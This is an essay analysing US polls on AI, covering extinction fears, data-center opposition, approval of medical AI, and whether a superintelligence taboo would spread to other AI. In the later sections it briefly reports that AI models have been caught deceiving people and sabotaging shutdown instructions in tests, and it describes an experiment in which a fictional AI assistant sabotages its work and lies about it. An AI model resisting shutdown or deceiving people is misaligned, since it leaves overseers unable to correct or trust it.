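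Another poll shows more directly that cost affects support for data centers. In a Politico survey described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. The danger from AI was the same in all three versions of the question, so the price must explain the drop. Initial support was higher than in the Quinnipiac poll, which suggests that answers depend a good deal on how the pollster asks.

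The votes against data centers are strong evidence of hostility toward the buildings, but much weaker evidence of distrust of AI in general or of an effect of extinction warnings. A person can vote against a data center and still use chatbots, just as people who use electricity object to power stations near their houses.

### What before-and-after polls can say about cause

Finding no change in pessimism after a warning is somewhat more informative than finding a rise, which many other events could explain. If the September warnings greatly worsened what people expect from AI in daily life, something else must have improved those expectations by a similar amount at the same time. That is possible, since useful new products and impressive discoveries also appeared in 2026, but it would be a coincidence. The Quinnipiac polls are therefore fairly good evidence against a large, immediate rise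 in pessimism about everyday AI, though they can't rule out a small rise or one that took more than three weeks to develop.

They also cannot show the effect of years of repeated warnings. If talk of extinction had made people slightly more hostile to AI every month since 2023, most of that effect would already be in the March figure, and a comparison with September's figure would miss that part.

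Other countries could serve as a control group. If concern had risen in the US in 2023 but stayed flat in a country where people used the same chatbots and newspapers largely ignored the letters, that would be good evidence that the letters contributed to the rise. So far, most of the evidence compares levels of concern between countries rather than changes over time. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed. Those countries also differ from the US in their economies, politics and experience of technology companies, so lower concern there doesn't show that warnings have frightened Americans.

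Pollsters could have learned more from a survey that happened to be in progress on 8 September, by comparing people interviewed in the days before Coxon's posts with people interviewed just after. The two groups would have lived through the same break-outs, layoffs and electricity bills, and would differ mainly in whether the news had reached them. The mathematical breakthrough announced that week would still complicate the comparison.

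Interviewing the same people again would also help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 US adults about AI in February and March and repeated many of the questions in June and July, which gives it a baseline from before the resignations. Its summer survey had a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If two separate samples each had that margin, the margin for the change between them would be about 4.9 points. If the same people answered both times and their two answers had a correlation of 0.6, it would fall to about 3.1 points, because much of the chance variation between samples would disappear. Researchers could then ask who had heard the warnings and check whether those people's views had changed more than everyone else's.

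## Do people who fear extinction still use and want AI?

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI may destroy humanity, and many say it is useful. If the same people hold both views, someone can come to fear extinction without turning against AI in general. But if different people hold them, the public may be split between those who dislike everything about AI and those who like it, and warnings could be moving people from one side to the other.

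The public as a whole fears harm from AI but still wants it developed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Americans were also optimistic about scientific advances in AI and wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar mixture in that month's AP-NORC poll. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same about promoting technological innovation.

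Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults about both extinction and chatbots in late October 2025. In that survey, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. The survey also found that 58% had used a chatbot and that 85% of those users had found chatbots helpful, which means about 49% of all adults had used chatbots and found them helpful.

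Many of the 53% may not firmly believe in extinction. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely, although they are hard to reconcile. Some people may use "likely" to mean that something could happen. In Jain's poll of registered voters, only 27% thought extinction likely.

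### Two majorities in one poll

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether they fear extinction from AI and whether they want doctors to use it, and 60 say yes to each question. The answers could combine like this:

| | Want doctors to use AI | Don't want it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear extinction | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Don't fear extinction | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In this example, only a third of the people who fear extinction want doctors to use AI, while everyone else does. But the totals would be the same if 36 people feared extinction and wanted doctors to use AI, 24 only feared extinction, 24 only wanted doctors to use AI, and 16 did neither. Then 60% of both the fearful and the rest would want doctors to use AI, so fear would make no difference. Someone who sees only the totals can't tell which case is true.

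The totals do set a minimum for the overlap, however. Since 60 and 60 add up to 120 and there are only 100 people, at least 20 must have said yes to both questions. The same calculation works for real polls. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 70% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences, and 61% supported research involving AI. In an Ipsos poll described in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% said that products using AI made them nervous, and 63% expected to use AI tools more in the future.

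| Survey | Worry | Approval or use | Share who gave both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | AI will likely destroy humanity (53%) | AI will likely help with problems like cancer (60%) | 13–53% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | AI will likely destroy humanity (53%) | Have used chatbots and found them helpful (49%) | 2–49% |
| Ipsos | AI products make me nervous (63%) | Expect to use AI tools more (63%) | 26–63% |
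| Eom and colleagues | AI will have harmful unintended consequences (70%) | Support AI research (61%) | 31–61% |

At least three in ten Americans expected AI to do unintended harm and still supported research on it. The minimums are much lower for extinction. At least 13% of people think AI will both destroy humanity and help with problems like cancer. For people who expect extinction and are satisfied chatbot users, the minimum is 2%, which is small enough to be sampling error. The true shares are probably a good deal higher. If belief in extinction and belief in cures were unrelated, 32% of people would hold both.

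### Approval depends on the use

Americans judge some uses of AI far more favorably than others. Between February and July 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what impact AI would have on 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one. Yahoo/YouGov asked whether several kinds of AI companionship were acceptable, regardless of whether people had tried them.

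| Use or area | Question | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Expected impact | 57% | 16% |
| Government services | Expected impact | 24% | 31% |
| Education | Expected impact | 29% | 40% |
| Mental health | Expected impact | 17% | 48% |
| Wearing a chatbot "companion" device | Acceptable? | 28% | 47% |
| Deep emotional bond with a chatbot | Acceptable? | 8% | 78% |
| Romantic relationship with a chatbot | Acceptable? | 6% | 83% |

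Most people in the survey had used chatbots. Americans can evidently condemn romance with chatbots almost unanimously and still find them helpful for answering questions or writing. But they were not reacting to a danger to humanity, so the results don't show that a fear of superintelligence would stay as narrow.

People are also wary of AI in decisions about individuals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 about using AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in any of these cases, and between 45% and 54% didn't want it used at all. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final decision, and 26% would allow the same for parole. So someone who welcomes AI in medical research may still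 object to AI deciding who gets an operation first.

Expectations about AI's future abilities are a poor guide to whether people approve of its use. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* asked how AI would compare with professionals in ten years, and 48% expected it to be better at predicting the weather, 34% at scientific research and 32% at diagnosing medical conditions. Few people have a reason to prefer a human weather forecaster, but many would want a human doctor even if they thought software made fewer mistakes.

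These differences between uses suggest that Americans don't simply reject anything called AI. But a milder general distrust might still lower approval of every use by a similar amount, leaving medical research at the top. In March 2026, people who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military's use of it for analysis, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*. Analyzing intelligence has little in common with driving a taxi, so these people may be wary of AI in general, though they may just want humans to make important decisions.

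### Comparing users with non-users

To find out whether people who fear AI also approve of it, researchers have to cross-tabulate the answers, breaking down the responses to one question by the responses to another. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 82% of adults under 30 had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of those 65 and over. Young adults are also more worried. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI was very risky for society, compared with 44% of those 65 and over. These age differences don't show that people who use AI more fear it more, because the young adults who use chatbots may not be the ones who are worried.

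In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, young adults also used AI more than older ones and were gloomier about its impact on the country. But when the center compared individuals by AI use, the heaviest users were the most positive. Young people must therefore be gloomier for reasons other than use, such as their job prospects.

The next table compares people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month with people who hadn't used it at all.

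| Answer | Heavy users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on medical research | 72% | 31% |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 29% | 54% |
| AI will have a negative impact on jobs | 57% | 58% |
| AI will have a negative impact on privacy | 69% | 68% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 63% | 71% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 60% | 64% |

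Heavy users were much more positive than non-users about AI overall and about its impact on medical research. But they were just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy, and most wanted more regulation. Even among non-users, slightly more people expected a positive impact on medical research (31%) than a negative one (27%), though with only 195 non-users that difference could easily be chance. None of the questions was about extinction, so the survey can't show whether heavy users and non-users worry about it equally, as they do about privacy.

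In the Rutgers survey, half of all adults described themselves as worried about AI, and so did 48% of the people who used it every day. Daily users made up 27% of adults, so worried people were almost as likely to use AI every day (about 26%) as everyone else (about 28%). The question was about worry in general rather than extinction, and people may have been thinking of their jobs or their children.

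Two other polls cross-tabulate beliefs about extinction, but not with AI use. In a survey of 1,110 US adults in late 2024, 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The share was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, so fear of extinction isn't confined to people who know little about AI and avoid it. But people may overestimate their knowledge. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, yet on average they judged only 49% of a set of statements about it correctly, hardly better than the 48% average for everyone. People who say they know a great deal may mainly be those who follow AI news and therefore see more warnings.

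The other cross-tabulation comes from Jain's poll, in which 27% of voters thought AI extinction was likely. More than nine in ten of them, or 25% of all voters, didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone soon would presumably give it a high priority. Many of these voters may think the danger is far off or that nothing can be done, and others may not have thought about it much before the pollster asked. If believing extinction is likely has so little effect on people's political priorities, it may not much affect whether they want AI in hospitals either.

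### Which comes first, fear or distrust?

When studies find that fear and distrust go together, that doesn't show that fear caused the distrust. Bullock and colleagues linked support for bans to trust as well as to perceived risk. People who trusted AI companies and AI technologies were less likely to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more likely to. Supporters of a ban therefore don't necessarily distrust everything, and some may support it because they trust the government to enforce it.

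Reverse causation could explain much of the link between perceived risk and distrust. A translator who loses most of her clients to chatbots might come to hate AI, then read a year later that it could destroy humanity and find that easy to believe. In a survey, she would report both fear of extinction and distrust of AI, although the distrust came first. She might even tell a pollster that extinction is likely mainly to express her dislike. If enough people answer like this, extinction fears and distrust will be strongly correlated even if no warning has ever changed anyone's opinion of AI.

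Researchers could run an experiment to test how much of the association between perceived risk and support for bans is causal. Bullock and colleagues found an association of 0.59 standard deviations. If it were entirely causal, an article that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations should raise support for bans by about 0.12. A clearly smaller rise would suggest that much of the association had another source, such as prior dislike of AI. The experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12.

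The same problem affects studies of experience with AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen predicted that people who had used ChatGPT more would be less concerned about AI, more supportive of its development and more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks. They surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and found that experience with systems like ChatGPT was one of the key variables associated with concern. They also cite earlier research by Horowitz and colleagues, which found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons.

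Using AI may reassure people, but people who like AI are also more likely to try it. In 2025, Gallup found that positive views of AI were closely linked with experience using it, and suggested that acceptance might follow as more people used it. But Gallup (2026) found that opinion worsened the next year. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. If using AI reliably made people like it, such a large increase should have improved opinion, unless something else worsened it at the same time. It is more likely that part of the link in 2025 existed because enthusiasts were the first to use AI.

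Interviewing the same people twice would help separate these explanations. If fear causes distrust, distrust should grow more among people who were afraid in the first interview than among people who weren't. If distrust causes fear, fear should grow more among people who started out distrustful. The Annenberg Public Policy Center already surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so it would only need to add a question about extinction.

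Such a study would have to account for inconsistent survey answers. When the center asked the same people twice about AI's impact on the US, their answers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others. Some people had changed their minds, but others had probably just answered carelessly, which makes two attitudes look less closely related than they are. If nobody had changed their mind, and questions about fear and distrust were both this unreliable, a true correlation of 0.5 between fear and distrust would appear in the data as only 0.32. The link between worry and daily use could therefore be somewhat stronger than the weak one found in the Rutgers survey.

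### Using AI without trusting it

Trust in AI has not grown as its use has spread. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of adults who had used AI tools rose by 22 points, while the share confident that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46% and the share angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, up 6 points since June, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years.

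People's use of AI doesn't by itself show that AI has no stigma, meaning a lasting mark of danger or disgrace that people attach to a technology without weighing each use. Employees who think AI is a menace may still use it to keep their jobs. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job required AI actually used it, about seven in ten of the people using it at work had to.

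Compulsion can't explain all AI use, since 68% of adults used AI for personal purposes. They presumably find it useful. Their use is good evidence against a stigma strong enough to make most people refuse AI, but weaker evidence that they approve of it. Someone can ask a chatbot for a recipe because it is quicker than searching, and still wish nobody had invented chatbots. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things."

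Use can also fall without opinion getting worse, so a change in use isn't a reliable sign of a change in opinion. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share of people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, a rise that chance wouldn't easily explain. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the US fell from 42% to 39%, which could be due to chance. Perhaps fewer people used AI because students needed it less in the summer.

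A better test of stigma would be to offer people two services of the same quality, price and speed, and tell them only one uses AI. If many people who fear extinction chose the service without AI, even for something harmless like a weather forecast, convenience couldn't explain the choice. Researchers could also ask whether people hide their use of AI from friends or colleagues, since people can use a product despite being ashamed of it.

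A stigma could restrict AI through politics even if nobody stopped using it. In Ng's account, fear stopped the construction of nuclear plants without households having to refuse nuclear electricity. Similarly, most heavy AI users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey opposed new data centers in their area, though perhaps only because of the noise or the cost.

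## How far would a taboo on superintelligence spread to other AI?

A taboo on superintelligence could hold back medical AI even if nobody's opinion of medical AI got worse. Suppose a hospital manager likes the software that helps her doctors read scans, but the company that makes it is also trying to build superintelligence. She might cancel the contract to avoid embarrassing the hospital. Taboos work partly because people avoid what they expect others to condemn. Most surveys don't measure those expectations, because they ask people only for their own opinions.

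A taboo on superintelligence could spread to other AI in four ways. Everyday AI systems share the name "AI" with superintelligence, often come from the same companies, and run on the same kinds of chips in the same data centers. People may also avoid safe systems because they can't tell which ones are dangerous.

### Polls that ask about superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the technology was safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. That month the institute also published a poll of 2,000 US adults, which the communications firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October.

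Survey respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI would pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled human experts at many tasks, including diagnosing and treating illness. Superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The descriptions also said that supporters expected benefits and critics warned of risks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the wording. The table combines its figures with those in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

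| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

People were nearly twice as likely to rule out superhuman AI as expert-level AI. But most of those who objected to superhuman AI also objected to expert-level AI. Among the 64% who chose either of the first two answers for superhuman AI, only 18% were ambivalent about expert-level AI or in favor of it. A taboo that appealed to these people would probably cover any AI that could work independently as a specialist doctor. It would be much broader than a taboo on superintelligence alone, but still far from covering the software that hospitals use to flag suspicious scans. The poll would have been more useful here if it had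 also asked about such software, with the same four answers.

The 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe don't treat it as unthinkable. Even the 30% who said "never" may simply consider it a bad idea. Max Tegmark cites human cloning as a precedent for the taboo. Gallup has for years asked Americans whether cloning humans is morally wrong, but pollsters didn't ask that about superintelligence in any of the questions described here.

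Other pollsters have asked about stopping superintelligence in different words. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, did so in 2023. The question in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) closely follows the institute's own statement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers a June poll. In September, Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar (Common Dreams), and Bryson Gillette ran another poll, which Mousicos (2026) describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

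| Pollster | Date and sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | 2023, US adults | Ban AI that is smarter than humans | 63% support |
| Future of Life Institute | February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe, with strong public support | 69% agree, 24% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
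| Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Support is highest for the mildest proposal, which would only require companies to show control first. The format of the question also affects the results. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. Those figures add up to 108%, so the wording must account for at least 8 points. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for the prohibition it asked about, and respondents to its February poll went through several arguments for and against human control of AI before they reached the question on superintelligence.

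In that February poll, 69% strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly, but only 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence. The share who weren't sure was 14% for the shutdown statement and 24% for the prohibition. The prohibition statement didn't define superintelligence, and people can hardly treat something as shameful if they don't know what it is.

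Polls that ask only about "AI" give totals similar to those for superintelligence. In late September 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, Labow reports, and 53% told Quinnipiac University that it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Opposition to superintelligence might be little more than general wariness of AI. In the Sentience Institute's survey, between 70% and 72% also wanted global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, so some people may reject anything that sounds like science fiction. These totals can't show whether superintelligence has a stigma of its own, because thinking that AI is moving too fast isn't the same as wanting to ban it. Pollsters could find out by asking a random half of a sample about banning superintelligence and the other half about banning AI in hospitals.

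### What people picture when they hear "AI"

If people think of AI as one thing, condemning part of it may make them distrust the rest. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey of 500 US adults on 30 October 2025. They were first asked a question that the polling firm Ipsos had used, whether they agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing when they answered.

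Most respondents had thought of tools such as ChatGPT. Others had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had imagined something futuristic and unlike anything they used. But the optimists and pessimists differed in whose lives they had considered. Among people who thought only about AI's effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or the power of large companies, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed.

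Extinction warnings are about society, so they might lower approval of AI by changing what people think about when they answer, even if nobody changes their mind about any product. If a campaign moved 10 people in every 100 from the individual view to the social one, and they then answered like others who take the social view, approval would fall by about 3 points. However, people explained their answers after giving them, and someone who already disliked AI may have looked for social reasons to justify it. Second Raven also asked about products and services, which probably made people think of everyday tools more than a question about "AI" would have.

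*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that people who object to AI making decisions are imagining an autonomous general intelligence rather than the systems in use. The paper offers this as a caution about interpreting surveys and didn't test it. If this is right, some of the distrust recorded in polls is already aimed at something like superintelligence, and naming that target more clearly might improve opinions of ordinary AI.

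The FrameWorks Institute ran a pilot study on whether reading a definition of AI changes what people think it is. The researchers asked 250 people to define AI and rate nine statements about it, such as "AI can develop a consciousness". Some defined AI as a sentient, autonomous entity. Each person then read one of five short definitions of AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data, and rated the statements again. Understanding improved on average, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people focus less on the idea that AI is conscious.

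One sentence can therefore change what some people mean by AI, at least for a few minutes. But everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. The pilot also predates ChatGPT, and its definitions might persuade fewer people now that many have talked to chatbots. The pilot didn't measure whether people who stopped thinking of AI as conscious became more willing to let doctors use it.

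The best experimental evidence that people blame other systems called "AI" for what one of them does comes from *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024). In its second experiment, 684 people read about an office assistant called Ezal, described as either an AI or a human. Ezal either followed the rules or deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind. People who read about the malicious AI thought worse of the morals of AIs in general, but those who read about the malicious human didn't think worse of humans in general. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found a similar difference in 13 studies with 3,724 people, who generalized more broadly from an AI's failure in government services than from a human's.

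These results should worry campaigners who use misbehaving chatbots as evidence about superintelligence. They are less relevant to warnings about systems that don't exist yet, because no superintelligence has done anything that people could blame on other AI. Manoli and colleagues measured whether people thought AIs would act morally and deserved moral concern, which is different from wanting to use them. We still lack an experiment that gives people one of two versions of the same warning, one about "AI" and the other about "superintelligence", and compares the effect on support for medical software.

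### The same companies and data centers

The companies trying to build superintelligence also make popular chatbots. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but pollsters haven't asked whether people avoid a company's ordinary products because of its plans for superintelligence. To find out, researchers could describe the same program for reading medical scans to everyone, but tell some people that it came from a university, others that it came from a small medical firm, and others that it came from a company building superintelligence. If people avoided the program only when it came from the company building superintelligence, the taboo would move customers to other suppliers without reducing the use of AI. That would harm patients much less than if people rejected the software itself, though smaller firms often build their products on the large companies' models.

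Restrictions on hardware could affect every kind of AI even if people's opinions of AI stayed the same. The Sentience Institute found that 64% of Americans supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and 63% supported banning the AI itself. Data centers of that size could also run translation software or search for new drugs. People who wanted only to stop superintelligence might therefore vote for a ban that also made these other kinds of AI scarcer or more expensive.

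Hostility to data centers has grown without general opinion of AI getting worse. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country was statistically unchanged. This suggests that stigma doesn't spread easily from data centers to AI in general. It doesn't show whether stigma would spread from superintelligence to data centers, since people have many local reasons to oppose them, as the November votes showed. Surveys could test this by asking whether people would accept a data center that served only hospitals.

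### Knowing which systems are dangerous

Many Americans don't know what existing AI can do. Bryson Gillette found that just under half knew AI could already deceive humans, and even fewer knew it could take action to avoid being shut down. Others overestimate what AI can do. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023, 20% of US adults thought some AIs were already sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was. Anyone in that 10% who supported a ban on sentient AI would, in effect, be asking to ban ChatGPT.

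Teaching people more about AI may not make them distinguish more sharply between superintelligence and other AI. Bryson Gillette scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the top scorers, 71% opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions and 72% opposed superhuman AI. Among the lowest scorers, the figures were 45% and 49%. People who know that today's models can deceive and resist shutdown have a reason to see them as early versions of the danger, so this knowledge could widen the taboo. But the link between scores and opposition is only a correlation, and top scorers were also older and more educated.

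Specialists would also have trouble telling superintelligence from other AI. The 2025 poll's description of superhuman AI included solving mathematical problems that humans have struggled with for centuries and inventing new technologies across several sciences. AI may acquire such abilities one at a time, in products people already use. If "superintelligence" came to mean whatever the newest model could do, the taboo would spread as AI became more capable.

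### Nuclear power and modified crops

People have judged medical uses of radiation separately from nuclear power. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while a group of experts put nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The groups were small and unrepresentative, but ordinary people clearly did not judge everything that involves radiation as harshly as they judged reactors. The word "nuclear" still alarmed patients, which is partly why doctors in the 1980s shortened "nuclear magnetic resonance imaging" to "magnetic resonance imaging", although the scan exposes patients to no ionizing radiation.

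Europeans made a similar distinction about genetic engineering. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, a survey report by George Gaskell and colleagues, found broad support across the European Union for gene therapy, which people considered useful and morally acceptable. Most opposed genetically modified food, which they considered risky and of little use. People with diabetes have also injected insulin made by genetically modified bacteria since the 1980s, without protests like those against modified crops. The survey can't show whether the crop controversy lowered support for gene therapy, but it does show that medicine kept majority support while the stigma on food was strong.

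AI is better protected than either technology was in one respect, because many people already use it. In a summer 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 59% of Americans said they had used AI at least a few times in the past month. Most Europeans could refuse modified food without giving up anything they valued, whereas someone who gave up AI might lose a tool they use at work every day. Regular users also find it harder to see AI as alien. But they can still support restrictions that they don't expect to hurt them.

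In another respect, a taboo could spread more easily within AI than it did within nuclear or genetic technology. Power stations are separate from X-ray machines, and genetically modified crops are separate from gene therapies, but a single AI model can write emails, interpret scans and help design its successor. The nuclear and crop surveys are therefore more reassuring about software that only reads scans than about medical uses of general-purpose models.

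### Would the line stay narrow?

Skeptics expect a taboo on superintelligence to become a taboo on AI because simple rules are easier to share and enforce. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using poison gas as his example. Two armies can both recognize a rule of "no gas", but if some gas is allowed, they have to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances. A rule of "no AI above a certain level of ability" leaves room for the same kind of disagreement, which a rule of "no AI" avoids.

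But a simple rule doesn't have to cover everything related to it. The norm against chlorine as a weapon has never stopped towns from chlorinating their drinking water, because people condemn the purpose, and anyone can tell a gas attack from water treatment. Superintelligence is defined by its capability, which outsiders can't easily see, so Schelling's argument is stronger against a taboo on superintelligence than it would be against one on, say, AI weapons.

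Skeptics also think politicians gain by choosing a wide target. By August 2026, many Republicans and some Democrats were trying to prove their "anti-AI bona fides" after having been close to AI companies, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Sanders is a useful test because Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In March he had proposed blocking all new data centers until Congress regulated AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). The superintelligence ban in his September bill was narrower, but the bill also included a broad pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

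Even the ban might cover more than superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and also systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The AI Policy Institute notes that researchers have already caught leading models sabotaging shutdown instructions in tests. Depending on how the final text defined that ability, the ban could cover models that people use now. The skeptics have a good case here, though one bill from two progressive lawmakers isn't much evidence about what Congress would pass.

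Support for bans that reach beyond superintelligence depends on the alternatives voters are offered. In the June poll, voters preferred a temporary ban on all AI more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Support for a ban on local data centers was likewise 57% when the alternative was centers with no AI rules, but 38% when it was centers with AI guardrails. The guardrails came with other benefits, such as retraining for workers, which probably exaggerates the fall. Still, a politician who campaigns for a ban will look more popular if voters aren't also offered regulation, and a yes-or-no ballot measure doesn't give them that option.

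Defenders of the taboo reply that the public already distinguishes between uses of AI. They want to preserve what Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes as controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Americans do rate medical research far above other uses of AI. The June poll also supports the defenders. In it, 82% of voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, and 66% preferred standards to a ban on all more powerful AI. At least 48%, and probably more, must therefore support restricting smarter-than-human AI while preferring standards to the broader ban.

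People may still want to stop an AI system even when they like one of its uses. In the 2025 poll, 83% of adults considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, yet 57% wanted to halt it until it was proven safe or never develop it, so at least 40% held both views. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found in March that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI had proved more accurate. That preference would still allow AI in every hospital, but it shows that approval of AI for medical research doesn't extend to letting AI practice medicine alone.

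No one has yet tested the defenders' other claim, that a narrow and clearly named target limits the spread. People answer polls differently when the target changes, but those answers can't show how people would view medical AI after a years-long campaign to attach shame to superintelligence.

### Why one warning can't settle it

A norm can develop through changes too small for a single-message experiment to detect. If each week's news lowered support for medical AI by 0.005 standard deviations and none of the effect faded, support would be 0.26 standard deviations lower after a year. Researchers would need more than 600,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a single week's effect. Nobody knows whether real effects build up like this.

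Party loyalty could also change the outcome. In the June poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI. Data for Progress found that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar bill. The proposals differ, so party loyalty may not explain the larger gap. But if one party made the taboo part of its identity, some of the other party's voters might reject it, and some of its own voters might extend it to every AI product their opponents praised. People who read an unsigned article in a survey aren't told which party supports the taboo.

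A law would also change behavior directly. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty its sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A hospital's lawyers might advise against any AI that could conceivably fall under such a ban, whatever patients thought of it. Surveys of the public wouldn't detect that caution. Researchers would have to interview hospital managers and insurers, or compare how quickly hospitals adopted AI in places with and without the law.

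### A direct test of spread

A randomized study could directly measure how far the taboo spreads. One group would read a warning about superintelligence that never mentions existing products, another would read an equally long and alarming warning about AI in general, and a third would read about something unrelated. Everyone would then rate their support for building superintelligence and for several everyday and medical uses of AI. To measure a taboo as well as an opinion, the survey should also ask whether it is shameful for a doctor to use AI, and whether other people would think so.

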